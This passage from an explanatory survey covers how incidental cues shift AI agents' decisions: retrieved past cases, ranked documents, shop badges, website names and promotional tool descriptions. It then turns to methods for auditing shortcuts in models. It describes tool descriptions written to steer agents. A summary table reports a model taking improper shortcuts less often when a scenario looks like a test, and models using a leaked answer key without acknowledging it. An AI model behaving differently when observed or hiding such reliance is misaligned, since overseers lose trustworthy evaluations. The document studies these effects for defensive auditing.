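Companies can also give a model past cases to help it decide new ones. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a past case's facts from its recorded outcome. One request comes from an Airbnb guest whose hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request is borderline. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six tries.

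The researchers then added three cases that were nearly identical to the request but had facts that called for denial, such as guests leaving the hot tap running. The model approved the new request in none of six tries when the recorded outcome of these cases was "deny", and every time when it was "approve".

They repeated this with 65 borderline cases under nine public policies, such as Apple's warranty and eBay's rules. They also removed the outcomes and compared cases that should be approved on their facts with cases that should be denied. The table gives the change in the approval rate in percentage points.

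| Model | Recorded outcomes changed from "deny" to "approve" | Facts changed from deniable to approvable, no outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

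Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect in every model, because strong cases made the new request look weak. When the strong cases were a cancelled stay and a flat with no running water, DeepSeek called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience. The model may be responding to what the new request lacks, or the strong cases may raise its standard for approval. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

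The researchers assigned the outcomes of the past cases themselves, and the instructions were to apply the written criteria to the facts. A real past decision, by contrast, can be legitimate evidence of how a company reads its own rules. The researchers also chose requests that DeepSeek decided both ways, so the effects are probably smaller for routine requests. When the three past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the outcomes on DeepSeek fell to 6.3 points and was no longer significant.

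In a more realistic version, a keyword search picked three cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes, or 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. If a company saved each new decision as a past case, one wrong refund could make another more likely, although Yao and colleagues did not test this.

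### Predicting the effect of a long context

An agent that researches a question may read dozens of documents that a search or recommendation system picked for it. If the selection is one-sided, the agent's answer may reflect the system's choices rather than the evidence as a whole. Testing every model and task for this with long contexts is expensive, so *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) examines whether the effect of five documents can predict the effect of 45.

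The documents were invented posts about remote work, and the models had to make six decisions about company policy. An office-centred choice scored 0, a hybrid one 1 and a remote-centred one 2. The measure was:

effect = average score after pro-office documents − average score after pro-remote documents

An effect of −1 means the documents moved the decision one full step in their own direction. Usman measured this effect with five documents on each side, then with 45 different ones, 35 one-sided and ten neutral. The prediction was that both effects would be equal.

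For three model families not used to develop the method, the short test ranked the 18 combinations of model and decision well (rank correlation 0.855). Its average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect. It flagged nine of the 13 combinations that had a long-context effect of at least 0.2 in either direction, and raised no false alarms. The four it missed included the model Apertus deciding how to organise teams, where the effect was −0.05 with five documents and −0.35 with 45.

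The test therefore helps find vulnerable combinations but can't show that the others are safe. It also covers only one topic, and most of the models were small. For three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent running on GPT-5.6 models, none of the 18 long-context effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the largest effect was −0.40, and 20 repetitions may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

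In a separate experiment, giving the small model Llama 3.2-3B a one-sided selection of pro-office documents changed 34 of its 50 decisions. Rearranging a fixed set of documents had no significant effect.

### Badges and positions in a shop

Order matters more when an agent has to pick one item from a page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop and assigned positions and badges at random, so differences in product quality can't explain their effects.

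The study fitted a formula similar to the one for the furniture shop's defaults. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge "Overall Pick" multiplied a product's odds of selection by 2.9. The table shows how each badge would change a 10% chance of selection.

| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

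Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so page design can't fully explain the effect.

An "Overall Pick" badge could be useful evidence if a shop awards it on merit. Here it carried no information, but the agents had no way to detect that. The effect of position is harder to justify, although real shops often put better products first.

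### How much extra an agent will pay

Counting how often an agent chooses the product with a cue can't show which of two strong cues has more effect. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo therefore raised the price of that product until the agent chose it only half the time. When two matched pairs of headphones had the same price, GPT-4o almost always chose the one with an added sentence, whether that sentence was a neutral fact or a claim that 10,000 customers had bought the product. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2%, while the sales claim offset one of about 13%.

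This premium also depends on how much weight a model gives to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, largely because it gave price little weight. Premiums for the same phrase also differ between models. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% for GPT-4o but 1.5% for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

Apart from Jev, most of these models are several generations old. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that position barely affected the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all the models tested. Cherep, Ma and colleagues report in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026) that nudges also shift agents' choices substantially and predictably. An earlier version of the study reports that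 simple nudges dominate when price and ratings don't distinguish the products.

### Preferred websites

A website's name can influence a model's choice as much as a badge does. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the real web for products, hotels and scientific papers. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others, even when the results met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

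These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the median model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, the figure was 2%.

The items may have differed in ways that the requirements didn't cover, so Song and colleagues also swapped the website names while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often under the preferred name. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. The effect was in the same direction for all 12 models, which is strong evidence that they relied on the name itself.

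The researchers also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, which they labeled with the names of invented shops. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the name was on the better product in half the pairs, the models showed no preference. The pneumonia models learned the same kind of shortcut from the hospital.

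At least part of the preference seems to come from agents guessing at missing information. When a listing had no price, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

### Advertising a tool to an agent

Agents also choose between tools, usually by reading short descriptions written by the tools' developers. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two identical tools after editing the description of one. The edit added a sentence that described the tool as the most effective for the purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11 to 1.

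The added sentence contains an instruction as well as praise, so a model might just be following the instruction. But GPT-4.1 also preferred a tool whose description ended with "This function is actively maintained", by 79.7% to 18.6%. Order had a similar effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6%, so the researchers tested every pair in both orders.

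Newer models still respond to sales language. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini chose the tool with the more promotional text 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time (50% would mean no preference). A "Sponsored" label reduced these shares by 26 and 29 percentage points, respectively. When both descriptions were neutral, GPT-5.4-mini strongly favoured the first tool and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second, so no single order is neutral across models.

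### What the agent remembers about the user

Some cues come from the agent's own notes about the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), Hagar tested six current models on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, and only a one- or two-sentence memory about the user varied. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited.

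One of the ten search results always contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited this article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited it. Citing the article doesn't mean endorsing it, and Claude may have considered it relevant to the user's theory. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, so the results don't just reflect the presence of extra text.

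Hagar wrote the memories and the agents could not change them, so the experiment shows the effect of a stored cue but not how often an agent would store a misleading one.

### Telling the agent to ignore the cue

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt, and several of these studies tried one.

| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Only certain sources may decide | Errors with untrusted competing statements fell from 14.9% to 9.5% |
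| Yao and colleagues | Past outcomes may be wrong, so apply the criteria | Effect of recorded outcomes on DeepSeek fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points |
| Yao and colleagues | Don't rely on past outcomes | The same effect fell from 39.0 to 29.1 points |
| Usman | The ranking may overrepresent one view | No reliable change |
| *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* | Ignore position | Little change |
| Song and colleagues | The website has no relation to the price | Preference changed by about 1 point or less |

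Instructions sometimes help, but none of these removed the problem. The first result also averages models that responded very differently. The policy cut Mistral's errors from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%. Developers therefore need to test an instruction on the model they intend to use, and again when they change models.

### Permissions, replays and stored outcomes

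A stricter approach is to enforce permissions outside the model. In the email example, the software could accept a recipient only from the user's request or the directory, whatever address the model wrote. Each argument would need its own rule, since a source allowed to supply the attachment might not be allowed to supply the recipient. Liao and colleagues tested only a written policy, not software that enforces one. Enforcement would also be of little help with a shopping agent, because every product on the page is a permitted choice.

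Developers can look for remaining problems with a counterfactual audit of logged decisions. They save everything the model received before a decision, including memories and tool results, and replay the decision with one field changed, such as the name of the website. Replaying it with nothing changed shows how much the action varies by chance.

Hagar's software, TRACE, supports this kind of comparison because it records the model's full context and can return the same search results in every run. The midterm experiment shows that the approach works in a research set-up, but it used prepared questions rather than product logs. OpenAI's replays of real Codex tasks changed the model rather than one field. Real logs look less like a test, but the saved tool results may no longer fit once the agent takes a different action, so the method works best for one decision at a time.

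A short audit like Usman's could help developers decide which tasks to replay in full. They would still need to check some of the tasks it didn't flag, since it missed four of the 13 substantial effects.

Companies that show past cases to a model should also check that the stored outcomes are correct. When Yao and colleagues reversed the stored outcomes, DeepSeek's agreement with human annotators fell by 23.9 points. They did not test a procedure for finding wrong outcomes.

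Even retrieved cases with correct outcomes lowered agreement with the annotators, by 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with showing no cases. Hiding the outcomes wouldn't solve this, because the facts of the cases alone also changed these models' decisions. A company should therefore also test whether its model decides better with only the written policy.

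## What the cases share, where they differ and what each test can show

The table gives one main result from each of the ten cases. The effects are in different units and some tests were much harsher than others, so the table doesn't rank the features by danger. Only the sepsis result comes from records of a product's ordinary use.

| Incidental feature | How it gets in | What was tested | Test | Size of effect | Ever legitimate? |
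|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, department and other circumstances of a hip X-ray | Injured patients go to particular departments | Research model | Matched test set | AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52 | Not for reading the bone |
| Surgical ink on skin | Doctors mark lesions that worry them | Product | Same moles with and without ink | False alarms rose from 17 to 58 of 107 | Not for an independent opinion |
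| JPEG compression | A picture's subject goes with how people save it | Research model | Same photographs, resaved | Accuracy differed by 2.7 points | Not for recognising objects |
| Doctors' orders in a sepsis alarm | Doctors treat patients they suspect of having sepsis | Product | Earlier cut-off for scores | AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, partly for other reasons | Yes, for planning beds |
| Email domain in an insurance quote | The insurer chose it | Product | Two quotes, one change | Price differed by 7% | Disputed |
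| Extra spaces in a patient's message | Careless typing | General language models | Edited messages, corrected for chance | Advice on home care changed 6.4 points more often | No |
| Author's nationality | A label in the prompt | General language model (DeepSeek) | Same text, new label | Average agreement fell by 6.2 points | Yes, if it bears on the claim |
| Answer key in metadata | A tag in the prompt | Open-weight language models | Same question with and without the tag | 1,531 answers switched, 30% without acknowledgment | Not in an exam |
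| Signs of a test | Wording of the scenario | Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment | Same task, one added line | Improper shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% of runs | Not if behaviour should stay the same |
| Untrusted note in an agent's context | Notes and records share one prompt | Open-weight language models | Same task with and without the note | Errors rose from 6.7% to 9.5% | Not for deciding the action |

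### Where the marks come from

In many of these cases, someone did something sensible that left a trace correlated with the label, and developers later collected that trace with the rest of the data. Hospital staff sent injured people to the emergency department, a dermatologist drew around a suspicious mole, and a doctor ordered antibiotics for a patient who looked septic. Developers can look for likely shortcuts by asking who produced each input, what that person already knew and what equipment they used.

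Extra spaces and system-prompt dates don't fit this pattern so well. The study of patients' messages didn't link stray spaces to how ill people are, and the dates changed answers without any seasonal pattern. Some models may be unstable, so that any small change in the input changes a few close decisions. If there is no correlation to remove, balancing the training data wouldn't help much, but cleaning up the text before it reaches the model might.

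The X-ray, skin and image models learned their cues by accident. The insurer deliberately used the email domain, and Epic included medication as an input to its sepsis formula. For the language models, the feature usually enters through the prompt during use.

An accidental shortcut often leaves evidence in the training data. A deliberately chosen feature is on a list of inputs, so anyone with access to that list can find it without a test, and the argument is mostly about whether its purpose justifies using it. The prompt is harder to track because a company can add a new memory or source label overnight without retraining the model, and earlier audits won't cover the change.

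How a model came to use a feature doesn't determine whether the model should use it. The insurer's choice was deliberate but is disputed, while an agent that had learned by accident to trust a company directory over a stranger's note would be right to do so.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it can establish | Access needed | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
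| Association in the data set | The feature goes with the label | Data that record the feature, but no model | The model can't detect the feature | A feature nobody recorded |
| Decodability | The model's embeddings contain the feature | Embeddings or activations | The model doesn't use the information | Information in a form the probe can't read |
| Matched evaluation | Performance depends on the balanced variables | Labelled cases with metadata, and the model's scores | Matching also removes a legitimate signal | An unrecorded variable |
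| Paired edits | The output changes with the feature | Permission to submit many inputs | The edit changes something else too | A yes-or-no answer hides a change in the score |
| Internal intervention | A particular part of the model affects the output | Weights and activations | The edit disrupts the model in general | The edit is at the wrong layer |

Internal intervention comes last because it can locate an effect inside the model, but it isn't always better evidence about a product. A customer who changes an email address and repeatedly gets a different price has good evidence that the pricing relies on the address, even without access to the model's weights.

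The result of a matched evaluation depends on the comparison set. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermark and animal, and 0.79 when half of each animal's pictures had the watermark. For networks trained without watermarks, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures were marked, so the watermark's interference with the picture can't explain most of the larger drop.

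The networks that had learned the shortcut still reached 0.86 on pictures with no watermarks. The missing mark probably pushed every prediction towards "cat", which would leave the ranking mostly intact. A developer who tested only on these pictures would have seen less than half of the drop.

Paired edits can miss an influence too weak to change the final action. Liao and colleagues also measured how strongly their models supported the right action, using log-odds. A competing statement lowered this score by 2.1 on average when marked as trusted and by 1.1 when marked as untrusted. If an action consisted of a single word with a probability of 95%, a fall of 1.1 would leave it at 86%, so the agent would usually still do the right thing, and an auditor who recorded only its actions could easily miss the effect. This measurement requires the model's probabilities for a chosen answer, which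 companies often don't provide for closed models.

### Readable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated the gap between decodability and reliance in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and gives each patch its own set of activations, called a token. A separate summary token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. The pictures contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, and the network counted all of them correctly.

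To find out which activations affected the answer, the researchers used activation patching:

1. Run the network on a picture with two objects, for which it answers 2.
2. Remove one object and run it again, for which it answers 1.
3. At one layer, copy the activations of a single token from the first run into the second.
4. Let the network finish and see whether its answer changes to 2.
5. Repeat this at other layers and with other tokens.

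In the final layers, a probe recovered the total count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer, perhaps because the summary token already contained the information needed for the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count less accurately, yet copying the token of an object that appeared in both pictures changed the answer from 1 to 2.

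The network as a whole did use the count, since counting was its task, but the copy the probe found in the final layers no longer affected the answer. An auditor who can identify the hospital from an encoder's embeddings could be looking at a similar copy. The experiment used only one network and very simple pictures, but one counterexample is enough to show that readable information need not be in use.

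The experiment also shows that an edit with no effect at one layer doesn't rule out reliance on the edited token. Copying the summary token in the middle layers had no effect, although the same token determined the answer in the final layers.

Better probes may narrow the gap. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to pick directions that fail when researchers edit them. It recommends setting the penalty's size by testing which probe works best in an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into separate features and removed some of them. The features that best matched a true-or-false probe were often not the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed its behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing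 those most closely aligned with the probe.

### Heat maps and the horse watermark

Saliency maps, such as those made for the COVID-19 detectors, are also called attribution maps. People often use them to check whether an image classifier relied on the right part of the picture.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and works backwards through its calculations, sharing the output among the pixels so that

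R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where f(x) is the output score for picture x and each R is the relevance of one pixel or colour value. If the score for "horse" is 8 and the pixels in the watermark add up to 6, the map attributes three quarters of the score to the watermark.

For some horse pictures, the map for the classifier that relied on the watermark highlighted the watermark. The map for the deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the watermark barely changed that network's prediction. In this case, the edits supported the maps.

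*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that "Clever Hans", a horse that seemed to understand questions, was reading the questioner's face. The horse couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. The horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, watermark in an upright picture, watermark in a wide picture, and wooden hurdles. The same method uncovered a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps themselves. The software had added padding at the edges of pictures to make them square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's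 output.

### When a map highlights whatever stands out

The success with the horse pictures may owe something to luck. Clark and colleagues applied the same method and others to their cats and dogs. They compared three kinds of network, for which the watermark in training was a clue to the animal, equally common on both animals or absent. For each map, they calculated

relative importance = average importance in the watermarked area / average importance in the whole picture

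The ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

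The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values. This hardly affected how well the networks classified the pictures. But some methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, which suggests that these methods were partly measuring brightness.

A network may also have a good reason to use an uninformative watermark. If the mark covers part of a dog's fur, for instance, the network may need to detect the mark to correct for it. A developer who removed this ability because a heat map highlighted the watermark could make the classifier worse.

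Clark and colleagues tested one common type of network with default settings, and importance was still slightly higher when the watermark was a clue. Their result weakens studies that relied on maps alone, but it doesn't contradict the horse study's conclusion about the watermark, which editing the pictures had confirmed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they linked one category to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

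To confirm which models relied on the cue, the researchers added it to pictures without it and counted how often the model switched to the linked category. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution maps, made with four different methods.
- Concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes.
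- Training-example rankings, which list the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

The maps could highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it. For hand X-rays, the maps of a model that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag (1 means identical). But the maps of normal models, which didn't rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on X-rays that contained it. The maps did not show the blurred background well, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

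The researchers compared the two models' maps on X-rays without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem, but their results are more mixed. For three of the four methods, the maps differed noticeably, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers themselves consider weak. However, a developer usually has only one of the two models, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

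The team also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
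| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median scores. Maps and concept scores made people a little less willing to recommend the spurious model even without a warning, but not enough to reject it. Only those who saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help find unknown shortcuts after all. However, even when a shortcut changes a model's explanations, they may not show a developer what is wrong.

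*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a shortcut that depends on a missing feature. A network trained on sheep pictures with an artificial patch often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The attribution map for one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training pictures.

Newer methods try to rely less on people judging maps by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a whole data set. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gave networks increasingly useful shortcuts and found that the importance its method assigned to real concepts fell along with the networks' accuracy on pictures without the shortcut, with correlations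 of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. These are better tests than a few striking examples, but the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted.

For now, a map is most useful for deciding what to edit. If it highlights a corner of the picture, the next step is to change that corner and run the model again.

### X-ray patterns without the physics

An October 2026 study from Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that had similar accuracy but seemed to reach their answers differently. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues trained them to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Crystals reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, and these "Bragg reflections" reveal how the atoms are arranged.

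Both networks were trained first on everyday photographs and last on 250 real diffraction patterns. One was also trained on simulated patterns in between. Both were highly accurate in ordinary tests, but attention maps and robustness tests indicated that the network without simulated training used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections.

The maps are more convincing for the network that used noise. Bragg reflections stand out, so a map might highlight them whatever the network had learned. The background is less conspicuous, so this is a less likely explanation for a map that highlights it. The robustness tests matter for both networks because they check what happens when the input changes.

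The extra training may have helped because the network had already learned to use the reflections before it saw the small set of real patterns. The result is more hopeful than that of the beans and beer experiment, since these patterns do contain the right answer and one of the networks apparently learned to use it.

Two other studies show how hard such maps can be to interpret. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) concludes from an attribution method that its model relies on physically meaningful features. That may be true, but Clark and colleagues found that the same method could respond mainly to bright parts of a picture. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a map suggested that a network was using apparently empty regions instead of the diffraction spots. The network may have learned a shortcut,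 or it may have used the absence of a spot, which can also be a clue to a crystal's structure. Changing the empty regions and the spots separately would help distinguish these explanations.

### An audit of a loan-approval agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent that reads loan applications, looks up each applicant's credit record and approves or refuses the loan. Applicants send their bank statements either as PDFs or as phone photographs, and some applications include a note from a broker. The bank could audit the agent as follows. All the numbers are imaginary.

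1. **Write down what the agent may use.** The bank allows the credit record and the figures in the bank statement. It doesn't allow the file type, the time of upload or the broker's opinion. It starts recording all of these so that it can match applicants on them.

2. **Look for associations.** Among past borrowers, 6% of those who sent photographs failed to repay, compared with 3% of those who sent PDFs. File type is therefore a plausible shortcut, especially if the agent sees past cases.

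3. **Compare similar applicants.** The agent approved 70% of applications with PDFs and 58% of those with photographs. Among applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit records, the figures are 68% and 63%. Financial differences seem to explain much of the gap, but the remaining 5 points could come from the file type or from something the bank didn't record.

4. **Replay real applications in pairs.** The bank takes 1,000 past applications with PDFs, photographs a printout of each statement and replays both versions with the same credit record and date. With the photograph, 70 approvals become refusals and 22 refusals become approvals, a net loss of 4.8 percentage points. If the file type had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Replaying the PDFs unchanged gives 12 changes in each direction, so the agent is somewhat random but not biased towards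 refusal.

5. **Check what else the edit changed.** In 40 of the 92 changed decisions, the agent had misread a figure in the photograph. Without these cases, 41 approvals became refusals and 11 refusals became approvals, a net loss of 3 points. The bank has to fix the misreading, but something else about the photographs also matters. It could be the format itself or the kitchen table visible around the paper, which the bank can test by cropping the pictures.

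6. **Test the sources separately.** The bank adds a false statement that the applicant has no debts, presented once as a credit record and once as a broker's note. It then repeats the second version with the real credit record missing. The agent ignores the note while it has the record but relies on the note when the lookup fails. The bank changes the software so that the agent can't approve a loan without a credit record.

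7. **Look inside the model if possible.** If the bank has the weights, it can edit the activations associated with photographs and see whether the gap disappears without making other decisions worse. If it doesn't, the paired replays are still good evidence of reliance. The agent's written reasoning may suggest other features to test, but its silence about photographs doesn't clear it.

8. **Repair the system and test it again.** The bank converts every statement into a plain table of figures and checks the figures before the agent sees them. It then repeats the replays on applications it hasn't used before. It tests the other forbidden features too, because a model that loses one cue may turn to another. The bank repeats the audit whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the stored cases.
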